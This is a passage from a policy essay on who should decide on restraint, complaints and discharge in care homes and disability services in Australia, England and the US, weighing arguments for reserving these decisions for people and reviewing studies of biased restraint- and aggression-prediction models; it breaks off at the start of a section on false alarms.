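# Keeping Decisions on Restraint, Complaints and Discharge in Care Services with People, Not Software

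## What are these decisions, and who makes them now?

Care homes, home care agencies and disability services have powers over the people they look after that few other businesses have over their customers. Staff can lock a door or give a sedative. Managers rule on complaints about their own workers. A provider, hospital or funder can end a placement and so make someone leave the place where they live. In Australia, England and the United States, rules set out who may make these decisions and on what conditions. Software is now used in all three kinds of decision, mostly to raise alerts, sort complaints and predict how long someone will need care. This raises the question of whether the law should bar software from making the decisions itself.

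A teaching case from Australia shows how a restraint decision can arise. "Mr Brown", a 79-year-old care home resident, has Alzheimer's disease, depression and osteoarthritis. On 20 January 2026 he became agitated and hit another resident on the head. Staff moved him away but could not calm him, so the home emailed his GP. The GP examined him, prescribed a short course of the antipsychotic risperidone and asked for two weeks of behaviour monitoring. Officials of the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission, the national regulator, presented the case in Primary Health Tasmania's *Aged care reform update* (2026), a webinar on restraint and prescribing.

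Complaints and notices to leave can arise in the same care home. Suppose a daughter finds finger-shaped bruises on her father's forearm after his morning wash and tells the manager that a carer handled him roughly. The carer says her father was lashing out. Someone has to find out what happened and decide what to do about it. Another family receives a letter giving their mother 30 days to leave because her shouting at night distresses the other residents. Someone made that decision too, perhaps after months of difficult conversations or after one bad weekend.

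### What counts as a restrictive practice

A restrictive practice is any practice that limits a person's rights or freedom of movement. Australian aged care law divides these practices into five kinds, and a restriction counts as one of them when staff use it primarily to influence the person's behaviour. The definitions below follow the Aged Care Rules 2025 as described in QLS Proctor's *Restrictive practices in aged care* (2026), an article by a senior member of Queensland's civil tribunal. Most of the examples come from *The Role of a Restrictive Practices Substitute Decision-Maker* (2026), a fact sheet for families from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing.

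| Kind | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical restraint | Medication, unless it treats a diagnosed mental disorder or a physical illness or condition, or forms part of end-of-life care | A drug to change someone's mood or behaviour |
| Environmental restraint | Limits on free access to any part of the person's surroundings, including objects and activities | A locked courtyard, or a walking frame out of reach |
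| Mechanical restraint | A device that prevents or restricts movement | A bed so low that the person cannot get out of it |
| Physical restraint | Force that prevents or restricts movement, apart from a reflexive guiding hand that keeps the person from harm | Holding someone's arms down during personal care |
| Seclusion | Solitary confinement in a space that the person cannot leave, or has reason to think they cannot | Taking someone to a room where they are alone and feel unable to exit |

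Because purpose matters so much, the same arrangement can be a restraint for one resident and not another. QLS Proctor gives a secure dementia wing as an example of environmental restraint. But in 2025 the Queensland tribunal found that a person who could not leave a locked ward without help was not under environmental restraint, because they were there mainly for psychiatric treatment and needed the help due to poor mobility.

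The "common myths" in the regulator's slides suggest that homes often get this wrong. One myth is that a door locked for safety does not count as restraint. Another is that agitation is a mental disorder, which would mean that a drug given for it is not a chemical restraint. Since agitation is not a mental disorder, Mr Brown's risperidone was probably a chemical restraint. In a second teaching case from the same webinar, a home phones a GP to ask for an "appropriate diagnosis" to put beside a new resident's quetiapine, another antipsychotic. That diagnosis would keep a restraint from being recorded as one.

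### Who decides on restraint

Except in an emergency, nobody in an Australian care home can authorise a restraint alone. A doctor, nurse practitioner or registered nurse must assess that the person needs it, and for chemical restraint the assessor must be a doctor or nurse practitioner. The provider must try other strategies first and record them. It may use the restraint only as a last resort to prevent harm, in the least restrictive form and for the shortest possible time. It also needs a written behaviour support plan that covers why the person behaves as they do, what to try first, and how long and how often staff may use the restraint.

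The resident must then give informed consent, or a substitute decision-maker must if the resident lacks the capacity to do so. The substitute is a person or body whose authority covers only restraint and whose refusal binds the home. Consent lapses with time, and whoever gave it can withdraw it. In its slides, the regulator shows a form on which a relative of "Mr Bill Jones" agrees to "the need for mechanical restraint". The regulator marks the form invalid, even though it is signed, because it contains nothing specific about the restraint and no evidence of a proper discussion. In an emergency, staff act first, then tell the substitute decision-maker as soon as practicable and document what they did.

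Who the substitute is depends on the state. The Victorian Department of Health's *Substitute decision-making and restrictive practices in aged care* describes the ranked list in that state's own statute. Queensland has no clear mechanism, so its tribunal has relied on general guardianship powers. In 2026 it accepted that an attorney under an enduring power for personal matters can consent. Where state law offers no route, or a tribunal is slow, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Restrictive practices in aged care* points providers to a national fallback list, which starts with the person the resident nominated, followed by the resident's partner. That list was due to end on 1 December 2026. The department's *Summary of amendments to the new Aged Care Act* (2025) gives the same end date for providers' immunity from civil and criminal liability over restraint in certain circumstances.

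People receiving care at home have less protection, and few witnesses are likely to be present. Before the Aged Care Act 2024 took effect in November 2025, the news site Inside Ageing noted that a home care recipient's care plan must cover any restrictive practice, but that the Act does not require such practices to be a last resort in people's own homes or require consent each time.

Disability services work differently again. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds most of this support in Australia, leaves consent and authorisation to the states, as Legal 500's *Enduring Guardians And Restrictive Practices* (2026) explains. A comparison that the Government of Western Australia publishes shows eight systems for eight states and territories:

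- New South Wales uses a panel of a senior manager and a behaviour support specialist, who must agree unanimously. It also requires consent.
- Victoria lets a provider's own authorised officer approve chemical and environmental restraint, but sends seclusion, physical restraint and mechanical restraint to a state official, the Senior Practitioner.
- In Queensland the tribunal authorises seclusion and containment, while guardians consent to longer-term chemical, mechanical and physical restraint.
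- South Australia allows seclusion only in an emergency, for at most two hours.

In six of the eight jurisdictions, authorisation does not require consent. A panel or official has the role that the family has in aged care. Most authorisations last up to a year, and New South Wales and Western Australia offer no statutory appeal.

English law starts with mental capacity, which under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 means being able to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision. If an impairment of the mind prevents this, others may act in the person's best interests, but staff may restrain the person only if they reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person and proportionate to the risk. Arrangements that as a whole amount to a "deprivation of liberty" under article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights also need authorisation.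 In care homes and hospitals, the local council must authorise them through the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards. The International Bar Association's *Rule of law* lists the protections this process provides: two independent assessors, a representative for the person, and a route to the Court of Protection, which hears mental capacity cases. In supported living and other community settings, a court must authorise the arrangements.

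From 2014 until June 2026, the case known as *Cheshire West* set the test for deprivation of liberty, which was whether a person without capacity was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) explains why the court overruled that case. Decision-makers must now weigh the type, duration, effects and manner of the restrictions, their purpose, and how normal the setting is. A person who lacks legal capacity can still give "valid consent" if they are aware enough of their situation to know, and to communicate, whether they are happy with it.

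This has made the decision depend much more on judgement. Lawyers call the ruling AGNI, and a law firm's note, Mills & Reeve's *Post-AGNI Decision* (2026), describes 18-year-old twins who live with locked external doors, one-to-one supervision and movement sensors for seizures. The court found no deprivation of liberty (DoL), partly because neither sister appeared to object. Weightmans' *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026) reports another case, in which a young woman in supported living also had locked doors and could not go out without a carer. Her wishes were unclear and in dispute, and the judge called the placement "clearly a DoL".

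The government expects far fewer authorisations in the long run, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026). Disability charities were alarmed because people who fall outside the definition of deprivation of liberty lose the assessors and the representative. Those people keep the general protections of the Mental Capacity Act and the Care Act 2014, such as care reviews and, in some cases, an advocate. Mondaq's *The Government’s AGNI Response* reports that ministers promised more guidance for autumn 2026 but announced no plans for legislation.

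American nursing homes that take money from Medicare or Medicaid, the two main public health insurance programmes, must follow federal regulations that were rewritten in 2016. Under 42 CFR 483.10 and 483.12, residents have the right to be free from physical or chemical restraints that the home imposes for discipline or convenience and that their medical symptoms do not require. When symptoms call for restraint, the home must use the least restrictive alternative for the least time and keep re-evaluating the need. The regulations also prohibit involuntary seclusion. Residents may refuse treatment. The home and the prescriber decide whether to use a restraint without needing prior approval from an outside panel or council, and inspectors review the decision later.

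### Who answers a complaint

Australia's aged care regulator defines a complaint as an expression of dissatisfaction with how a provider or worker has met their obligations, where the regulator needs to help resolve it. Families can also complain to the home itself, and the regulator will often send them back there, since it can require the provider to resolve the matter with the complainant and report back. The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission's *Aged Care (Dealing with complaints and feedback) Guidelines 2025* (2025) give the decision to a Complaints Commissioner, who triages each complaint by risk, gathers information, acts on it, issues a written determination and then reviews how the process went. Before finalising the determination, the Commissioner normally shows the complainant a proposed version and asks for their views. Someone who disagrees with a decision to close the case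 has 42 days to ask for reconsideration by an officer who took no part in the original decision and is at least as senior as the person who made it.

The daughter with the bruised father might not know that she is alleging restraint. The Department gives holding someone's arms down during a wash as an example of physical restraint. If the home did this without meeting the rules, it may also have to report the incident to the regulator. Staff who file her complaint under "staff attitude" would miss the restraint and the possible need to report it.

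In the United States, the home handles a grievance first. Under 42 CFR 483.10, it must make prompt efforts to resolve the grievance and must appoint a grievance official. The official, who usually works for the home, oversees the process, leads any investigation and issues a written decision. The decision must include the steps taken to investigate, the findings, whether the home confirmed the grievance, and any corrective action.

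### Who can end a placement

Discharge here means ending or moving a person's placement, whether the care provider, a hospital or a funder initiates it. The American rules are the most detailed. Under 42 CFR 483.15, a nursing home may discharge a resident against their will only if it cannot meet their needs, they have recovered enough not to need its care, their presence endangers other people, they have not paid after reasonable notice, or the home is closing. A physician must document the reason for the first three grounds. The home normally gives 30 days' written notice that states the destination and how to appeal, and sends a copy to the state's long-term care ombudsman, an independent advocate for residents. The resident stays during an appeal unless that would endanger someone's health or safety. This exception could apply to a man like Mr Brown, whose behaviour would be the reason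 for the notice.

Australian providers that stop delivering residential care must ensure that suitable alternative accommodation is available, either with another registered provider or in a place that better suits the person's long-term needs. *Countdown to compliance*, a summary of the new Rules by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, describes this requirement as an amendment the government made before the Rules took effect. A funder, by contrast, can end a stay without any notice to leave by ceasing to pay.

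### Dependence, capacity and delay

All three decisions affect people who depend on the decision-maker. Someone who complains about a carer may still need that carer for their next wash. The Australian regulator accepts anonymous complaints, but it can then take only steps that do not require the person's identity, which rules out much of what a family would want.

Many of these people also cannot object in a way that others will recognise. The English guidance tells practitioners to ask "how do we know what this individual actually understands and wants?" and warns that compliance is not consent. People may stay quiet because they fear the consequences, do not want to be a burden or are sedated. A chemical restraint can therefore suppress the objection that would trigger a legal safeguard.

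These decisions can take months. An Australian complaint normally takes up to 90 days. If the family then takes all of its 42 days to seek reconsideration and waits another 60 for the answer, more than six months will have passed since it first complained. In England, Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026) recounts the case of TW, a care home resident who repeatedly objected to her placement. She lived under the arrangements throughout the eleven months between the start of her court challenge in October 2025 and the hearing on whether she was deprived of her liberty, on 9 September 2026. By then the council's assessor, whom the judge regarded as extremely experienced, had concluded that she was not deprived of her liberty. But the assessor had been unable to meet TW, a social worker's evidence gave a different picture, and the council ended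 up neutral.

### Where software enters

An automated decision is one that software makes with no meaningful human involvement, whether the software learns from data or follows fixed rules. For example, a door might lock itself when a sensor detects a particular resident nearby. An advisory tool gives an output that a person can weigh and reject, such as a falls-risk score that a nurse may disregard. A determinative tool's output decides the outcome, in law or in practice. One example is Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital assessment whose fixed rules have set older people's home care funding level and priority since November 2025. An advisory tool can become determinative without any change in the rules if the staff who could reject its output never do.

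Override is a person's power to replace the software's result with their own decision. A reserved human decision goes further, because a rule or policy requires a named person to make it and bars software from doing so. Consent to restraint in an Australian care home already comes close to being a reserved decision, because it has to come from the resident or from someone with legal authority to decide for them.

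Software currently affects the use of restraint mainly through sensors, cameras and alarms that prompt staff to act. It also logs, sorts and ranks complaints, and language models can draft the replies. In discharge, software predicts how long a person will need care, and this prediction can set an end date before anyone at the home has considered issuing a discharge notice.

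## Why should a person decide, even if software predicts well?

Suppose a care home installs a monitoring tool that is better than its nurses at predicting which residents will hit someone in the next few hours. One evening Mr Brown's score rises and the door to his corridor locks automatically. The nurses would make more mistakes than the tool, so his family needs a reason for wanting a nurse to decide that doesn't depend on accuracy. If there is no such reason, the case for leaving the decision to a person lasts only until the software is good enough.

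Legal scholars and philosophers have debated a "right to a human decision" mostly in the context of courts and welfare offices. *The right to human decision* distinguishes three versions: a right to have a person review a machine's decision, a right to opt out and have a person decide instead, and a rule that keeps machines out of certain decisions. Reserving a decision for people is the third and strictest version, and some of the arguments for it support only a right to human review.

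Later writers have had to answer the scepticism of Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examined the possible justifications for such a right and found that none supports a general one. He suggested a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. He was considering decisions that the state makes in bulk, with plenty of past data to learn from. Funding decisions in care resemble these much more closely than a decision to restrain one man on one evening does.

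### Reasons that fade as software improves

The common objections to automated decisions are that software makes mistakes, lacks information that a person on the spot would have, and treats some groups worse than others. Better models weaken all three objections, but the one about unequal treatment least.

Huq notes that courts ask whether a process keeps errors to an acceptable level across all its cases, and do not promise anyone a correct decision. By that standard, the decider who makes fewer errors is the better choice, whether a person or software. One study he cites found that, among defendants charged with domestic violence, following a model's predictions would have cut the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20% to 10%. Letting people override guidelines or software does not always help either. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory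 in 2005, sentences varied much more from judge to judge, and in some places the gap almost doubled. Probation officers who overrode a risk assessment tool made its predictions less accurate overall.

Cases in which the software lacks information are more sympathetic. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and nobody found the mistake until one official took the trouble to look. Huq argues that the agency should repair the data, which helps everyone, because reviewing cases one at a time leaves the faulty system running. A care home could similarly argue that if the tool did not know Mr Brown had toothache, the home should record toothache.

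Bias is harder to fix. There are several common ways to compare false alarms between groups, and making the groups equal on one makes them unequal on another. Greater accuracy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. People who make these decisions face the same problem, though, and they usually make more errors than software does.

Langford (2020) asks critics to compare machine failure with human failure. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply that this comparison is too simple, because deciding about people involves emotional and moral considerations as well as prediction. Calling a tool "better" is also difficult in practice. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. The home's tool could predict every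 blow correctly, and the residents could still be worse off if staff responded to each alert with a sedative.

### Judging this person, now

The argument that comes most naturally to care professionals is that restraint calls for a judgement about one individual:

1. Restraint must be necessary and proportionate under English law, and a last resort in Australian aged care.
2. A prediction is an estimate of how likely an event is, drawn from what happened to people with similar records.
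3. That likelihood does not settle whether something gentler would work, or how much the restraint would cost this particular person.
4. So nobody can read the decision off the prediction. Someone has to judge the person's own situation.

Geddes and Daly make this point more generally, about courts and public administration. Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms take their authority from whole populations, whereas law has traditionally claimed to look closely at the individual. Daly argues in *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice* that government decisions owe their legitimacy partly to discretion that responds to context, and that relying too much on automation removes that discretion.

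Huq is not persuaded that people decide so differently from software. Seat-belt laws and school vaccination rules rest on evidence about populations, and he sees no reason why bail or parole should need a different standard. Designers can also give software evidence about the individual. Human judgement may draw on less information than its defenders suppose. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees using a handful of cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. A night nurse with forty residents may not use many more cues. Discretion also produces unwanted variation between decisions, which psychologists call noise. For example, one manager may lock the courtyard on Friday and another open it on Monday, though nothing about the resident has changed.

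These are good points about prediction, but the third premise is about values. Deciding whether a locked courtyard is too great a restriction on a man who spends his mornings in the garden requires a value judgment. There is no set of correct answers for a model to learn from, so it isn't clear what a "more accurate" answer would be. Huq concedes that machines are unfit for decisions with "ethical or normative components", which seems to cover every decision that depends on proportionality.

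He presented this as a technical limit, though, and he was writing about systems trained to predict one fixed variable. Language models can now take a description of a case and write out the alternatives and the harms on each side, perhaps more carefully than a tired nurse would. His argument is therefore sound against letting a risk score lock a door. It also shows that someone or something must weigh the individual's circumstances, but it doesn't establish that this has to be a person rather than a general model that reasons about the whole case.

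The argument for individual judgement applies best to restraint, and next best to the discharge of a resident whom the home considers dangerous. It does little to help a resident facing discharge for unpaid fees. Huq observes that little is left to individual judgement where the law lists the relevant facts in advance.

On complaints, Huq's own analysis helps the case for a human decision. He borrows an example about a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. Both beliefs are reasonable, but only the friend's would have been different if the screen had been red. Huq accepts that this difference matters when a decision assigns responsibility for a past event. The daughter with the bruised father wants to know what happened that morning. A model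 may correctly calculate that most such bruises have innocent causes, but its output would be the same whether or not this carer gripped too hard. Finding out means interviewing the carer and looking at the arm. Software could conceivably help with that too, so the example rules out deciding complaints by base rates but doesn't rule out machines.

### Being heard by someone who can change the outcome

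American administrative law has long required notice of a decision and an opportunity to be heard. Danielle Keats Citron, a law professor, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation was hollowing out both. People got no meaningful notice of why a system had ruled against them, and hearing officers tended to presume that the computer was right. Programmers also altered the rules when they turned them into code, where neither the public nor the courts could review the change. Her concern suggests an argument like this:

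1. Before a decision takes away someone's liberty or home, or dismisses their grievance, they should have a fair chance to change it.
2. The chance is real only if the decider can take in reasons that nobody foresaw, and has the power to act on them.
3. Software takes in only what its designers provided for.
4. So the decider should be a person.

The claim about software is now weaker, because a resident's daughter can type or speak whatever she likes to a language model and get a response. If the provider lets the model's answer change the result, she has had some kind of hearing. Huq adds two objections that have some force in care. First, wealth, education and class are likely to predict who appeals to a human reviewer, so in a care home the residents with persistent relatives would benefit most. Second, being judged by a person can be humiliating. He mentions users of a therapy chatbot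 who find it easier to talk to because they "don't feel judged". Some residents might well prefer to tell a screen that staff left them in a wet pad. On this view, insisting on a human listener for its own sake may be "little more than an aesthetic preference".

The best answer is that listening to residents gives them a say in the decision, as well as supplying information. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, opens with a passage from Plato about two kinds of doctor. The doctor who treats slaves rushes between patients and prescribes without listening or explaining. The doctor who treats free people questions the patient and their friends, explains the illness, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Tasioulas contrasts this with the view of writers such as the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, for whom "what matters is the result, not the process". By Volokh's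 maxim, the two doctors would be equally good if they cured equally many people, even though only the free patient could refuse treatment.

Restraint in an Australian care home needs consent from the resident or a substitute decision-maker. Software cannot give that consent, however accurate its predictions become. A model might predict what a woman with dementia would have wanted more accurately than her husband, but his authority comes from her choice of him or from the law, not from his skill at prediction.

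The argument from consent is also limited, because consent requires a person to agree on the resident's side but does not settle who proposes the restraint. If other rules did not require a clinician's assessment, a home could in principle let software propose a restraint and still get valid consent to it. Where disability systems authorise restraint without consent, the argument must rest on the weaker claim that people deserve a hearing.

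That weaker claim suits complaints best, since someone who complains is asking for an answer, but it does not suit every complaint. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Cary Coglianese, a law professor who sides with Huq, points to eBay's fully automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers. Its users are more inclined to return than customers who never had a dispute. A family complaining about a lost cardigan may want it replaced quickly and not much care whether a person or software arranges it.

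### Someone who answers for the decision

Tasioulas's own objection to machine judges rests on what he calls process values, among them answerability and reciprocity. In an interview published as Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he grants for the sake of argument that AI might reach better outcomes, which he calls "a massive 'if'", and says it would remain doubtful whether such systems could be answerable for their decisions. Put in terms of care, the argument runs:

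1. Whoever confines a person, ends their placement or dismisses their grievance owes them reasons, and must stand behind those reasons.
2. Standing behind reasons means facing questions about them and bearing the professional or legal consequences if they are bad.
3. Software bears no consequences. A nurse can lose her registration.
4. So the decision should belong to someone who can bear them.

A nurse who may have to explain a restraint to her professional body has a motive, at the time, to refuse one that she thinks is wrong, even if her manager wants it. A resident can sue the provider, and a regulator can sanction it, whether a nurse or a program locked the door, but those penalties come later, and a large provider can treat them as a cost of doing business. Huq points out that officials often act without giving reasons, and that designers build reasons into software long before anyone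 encounters it. The reasons built into software are general, though, and the resident's family will want to know why the home restrained him.

Making a named person answerable for a decision means little unless that person had the time and information to reach their own view. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits, meant to cut the time for each from three hours to five minutes. A human referee reviews each draft and signs it if they agree. If they disagree, they revise it and the state agency investigates the discrepancy. The referee therefore answers for reasons that someone else's software wrote, and only disagreement brings extra scrutiny.

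The care sector's statements do not quite settle who that person is. The University of Oxford's *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care*, which more than 70 organisations and individuals helped to produce, describes responsibility for AI as shared between government, technology developers, users and others. This is a sensible account of who should be careful, but it would be little help to a daughter who wants to know whom to ask about a decision.

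Answerability is a reason to leave decisions to people even when software predicts better, so it is a large part of the case for reserving them. But if staff wrongly overrule a more accurate tool, some residents will be locked in at night when the software would have left their doors open. A nurse could still look at the score, which should reduce this harm, but Huq's evidence on overrides suggests that some would remain. For restraint and discharge, where the law already expects a clinician or manager to justify the decision in writing, the remaining harm seems justified. It is much harder to justify for sorting complaints by urgency, where a delay can leave a resident with the carer who hurt them. Tasioulas accepts that process values do not by themselves show that AI can never properly replace a human judge.

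### When the decider also runs your home

A bank customer who loses an argument with the bank's software can change banks. For a care home resident, things are different:

1. The resident relies on the provider for food, washing and a place to live, and often on one funder to pay for them.
2. Contesting a decision is slow and risky, and many residents are no longer able to do it.
3. Wrong decisions therefore tend to stand.
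4. So protection has to come before a decision takes effect, and has to work for residents who never ask for it.
5. A rule that a named person must decide provides that protection.

Much recent writing relies on the right to contest decisions as a safeguard. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right modelled on due process, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. A man with advanced dementia could receive that information and be unable to use it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that where deciders cannot give people enough support to contest a decision, it is questionable whether they should automate it at all.

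Huq also doubts that individual rights do much about unequal power, because scattered individuals under pressure from a large organisation are poorly placed to use them. Half a century of procedural rights in American criminal justice has made him pessimistic. His objection ends up helping the case for reserving decisions for people, because it counts heavily against giving residents an opt-out but less against a rule that binds the provider whether or not a resident invokes it. The small print of a contract should not override such a rule either. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that vulnerable people should not be induced to give up basic rights, even if some calculation suggests they would be better off. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for red lines where nominal consent cannot legitimise high-stakes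 automation. A clause in an admission agreement, signed in the week a family is moving their mother out of her house, would be a good example of nominal consent.

The argument from dependence is weakest at its last step, because the person the rule names may be the one the resident fears. A manager who rules on a complaint about her own staff has colleagues to protect and shifts to fill, and software from an outside supplier has neither. UKAuthority's *Judge sounds serf warning on digital public services* reports a warning by Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, that the individual "seems powerless in the face of machine systems". Yet in a later speech, Sales (2025) said that AI, used imaginatively, could make administration more responsive to individual needs. Dependence is a reason to have an independent decision-maker, like the fresh officer who reconsiders a closed complaint in Australia.

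A human decision also slows things down. Huq observes that automation reduces the effort of using a power each time, so requiring a human decision adds friction, and whether that is good depends on the activity. Restraint is meant to be rare under both Australian and English law. If a nurse has to do an assessment and phone the family for every locked door, homes will probably lock fewer doors. The added delay does harm in complaints, which are already slow.

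This argument weakens as software improves, because a more accurate tool would leave fewer wrong decisions to contest. But it still applies to the remaining mistakes, which would be just as hard to undo. It is strongest for discharge, since a resident who wins an appeal after moving out may find that her room has been given to someone else.

### What the public prefers

*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States through an online panel between April and August 2025. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of four scenarios and rated, on a five-point scale, how acceptable it would be for a person, and for an automated system, to assess the risk behind the decision. The table shows the share who found each at least somewhat acceptable.

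| Scenario | Person | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage rate | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Health insurance premium | 49% | 48% |

The preference for a person was statistically significant in every area except insurance. It was large for jobs and mortgages and small for prison sentences, where fewer than half of the participants were comfortable whether a person or software decided. Participants from minority groups were less accepting of automated sentencing than other participants.

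Only some of the participants' reasons lose force as software improves. Many valued people's ability to consider more than the numbers, to show compassion, or to recognise that someone has changed. Others worried that nobody would be accountable for an error, or that they could not appeal a result they did not understand. They also saw the faults of human deciders, such as prejudice, moods and pressure to meet quotas. When the researchers made participants trade fairness against accuracy, between 68% and 80% chose the more accurate options, even when those options were moderately or strongly biased.

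Participants in the survey were not told that the software was more accurate than the people, so we don't know how many would still want a person to decide if it were. Huq describes a case that comes closer to showing this. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgement, which found far fewer. Huq counts this as evidence of public anxiety about machines, but the residents also had reason to distrust the city because it had let lead into their water.

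Coglianese expects the preference for human decisions to fade as automated services improve, and thinks the public may one day demand machine decisions. He may be right about mortgages, but it is harder to predict views about care from these numbers, because none of the scenarios involved care and the oldest age group that Bosri and colleagues report is 56 to 65. Someone who has depended on the same night staff for three years may trust human judgement more than these participants did, or much less.

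## What can go wrong when software decides on restraint?

A door that locks when Mr Brown's score rises depends on several earlier steps. Staff write incident records, a developer trains a model on them, the model scores each resident, and the door locks or staff respond based on the score. Staff then record that response, and their record may be used in the next round of training, so a mistake at any step can end up in later training data.

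Researchers have studied the middle of this chain much more than its ends. Most worked with psychiatric hospitals and ran their models on past patients' records, so nurses never saw the scores and no doors were locked because of them. Their work gives a fair idea of how often such software would be wrong, but much less idea of what people would do with it.

### Learning from what staff did

In *A Risk Prediction Model for Physical Restraints Among Older Chinese Adults*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied 1,026 older residents of six long-term care facilities in Chongqing, China. Two observers checked each resident three times and found that staff were physically restraining 265 of them. The researchers then trained models to identify those 265 from 15 facts about each person, such as age, mobility and cognitive function. The best combination of models reached an AUC (area under the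 curve) of 0.95. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen restrained resident above a randomly chosen unrestrained one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

The model predicts the behaviour of staff in those six facilities well, but its calculation does not include whether a resident needed restraint or was any safer because of it. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that restraint protects people poorly and is associated with pressure ulcers, fractures, depression and death.

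All 15 facts also describe the resident. The researchers list staffing levels, ownership and carers' attitudes among the known influences on restraint, and the rates they cite from other studies range from about a quarter of long-term care residents in Chongqing to more than half in Hong Kong. A model with no data on staffing will attribute to the resident any restraint that a short-staffed night shift caused. The researchers also left out bed rails, because these facilities raise them routinely and can lower them when needed. Practices that a home regards as normal can easily be left out of its data.

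Wang and colleagues want facilities to use their model to identify early which residents are at risk of restraint, so that staff can avoid restraining them. A model of staff habits is quite useful for that. It would be a terrible guide to whether to restrain someone, because the homes that restrained people most would get the software that recommended it most.

Staff opinions shape the inputs too. Danielsen, Fenger and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting mechanical restraint of psychiatric inpatients by applying machine learning*, used hospital records from central Denmark to predict which patients staff would mechanically restrain within three days of admission. Nine of the ten strongest predictors came from clinical notes. If a nurse writes "threatening" in the notes and a colleague on the next shift reads it and restrains the patient, the model will treat the word as a sign that a patient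 will be restrained.

Models of aggression are usually trained to predict incident records, which depend on what staff count as an incident. One carer might write up a slapped hand when another would not. After Mr Brown hit his neighbour, his GP asked the home to monitor his behaviour for two weeks. This was sensible, but staff who are watching a man closely will probably record more about him than about the resident next door who shouts just as often.

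### Who gets flagged by mistake

*Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care* tested whether these distortions affect some groups more than others. The researchers used the records of 17,703 patients who received acute care between January 2016 and May 2022 at the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health (CAMH), a large psychiatric hospital in Toronto. They used 42,719 days of observation to train several models to predict aggressive incidents. The best model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Its AUC was 0.812.

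They then compared two rates across groups. The true positive rate is the share of patients who did become aggressive whom the model had flagged. The false positive rate is the share of patients who did not become aggressive whom it flagged anyway. Under a standard called equalised odds, a fair model has the same two rates for every group, and this model failed on both. False positives were more common among:

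- Black and Middle Eastern patients
- men
- patients whom the police had brought in
- people in unstable or supportive housing

Middle Eastern men had the highest false positive rate of any combination of ethnicity and gender. Patients who arrived in a police car were also more likely to be flagged than equally calm patients who did not.

The study covers one hospital and a model that nobody used on a ward. The true gaps may also be wider than the measured ones, because the researchers could check predictions only against staff records. If staff are quicker to log a raised voice as aggression when the patient is Black, some false alarms about Black patients will count as correct predictions.

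This skew predates the software. Dharma and colleagues (2024) found inequities in risk assessments by the hospital's own staff too. The main drivers were severe mental illness and what they call systemic factors, such as admission by police and housing status. Removing race from a model's inputs would probably achieve little, because the police and housing data would carry much of the same information.

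At another Ontario hospital, the Waypoint Centre for Mental Health Care, the errors were in the opposite direction. *Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events*, by Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues, describes PRIME, an early warning system built from the records of 4,651 patients there. Once a day, PRIME estimates whether staff will log an adverse event, such as violence, self-harm or a suicide attempt, in the next 24 hours. On records from 2024 it had an AUC of 0.81, against 0.61 for the hospital's existing seven-item checklist, the Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression (DASA). The comparison slightly favours PRIME because the checklist covers only aggression.

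Recall, or the true positive rate, is more worrying. It fell from about 0.75 in development to 0.30 on the 2024 records, so PRIME missed seven events in ten. Recall was 0.38 for white patients and only 0.16 for Black and First Nations patients, so PRIME missed about five in six of their events. The figure for Black and First Nations patients is uncertain because the 2024 data included only 73 Black and 19 First Nations patients. Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute the gap to the small number of these patients in the training data.

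Which kind of error is worse depends on how staff respond to a flag. If they send a nurse with time to talk, Black and First Nations patients would get less help than others under PRIME. If they lock the patient in a room, using the CAMH model would mean locking up calm Black and Middle Eastern patients more often than other calm patients. A hospital that measured fairness before deciding how staff should respond to a flag could easily correct the wrong error.

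### One flag in seven

Even a model that treated every group equally would raise mostly false alarms if few of the people it scored were restrained. *Algorithmic Prediction of Restraint and Seclusion in an Inpatient Child and Adolescent Psychiatric Population* (2020) gives realistic figures for an example.

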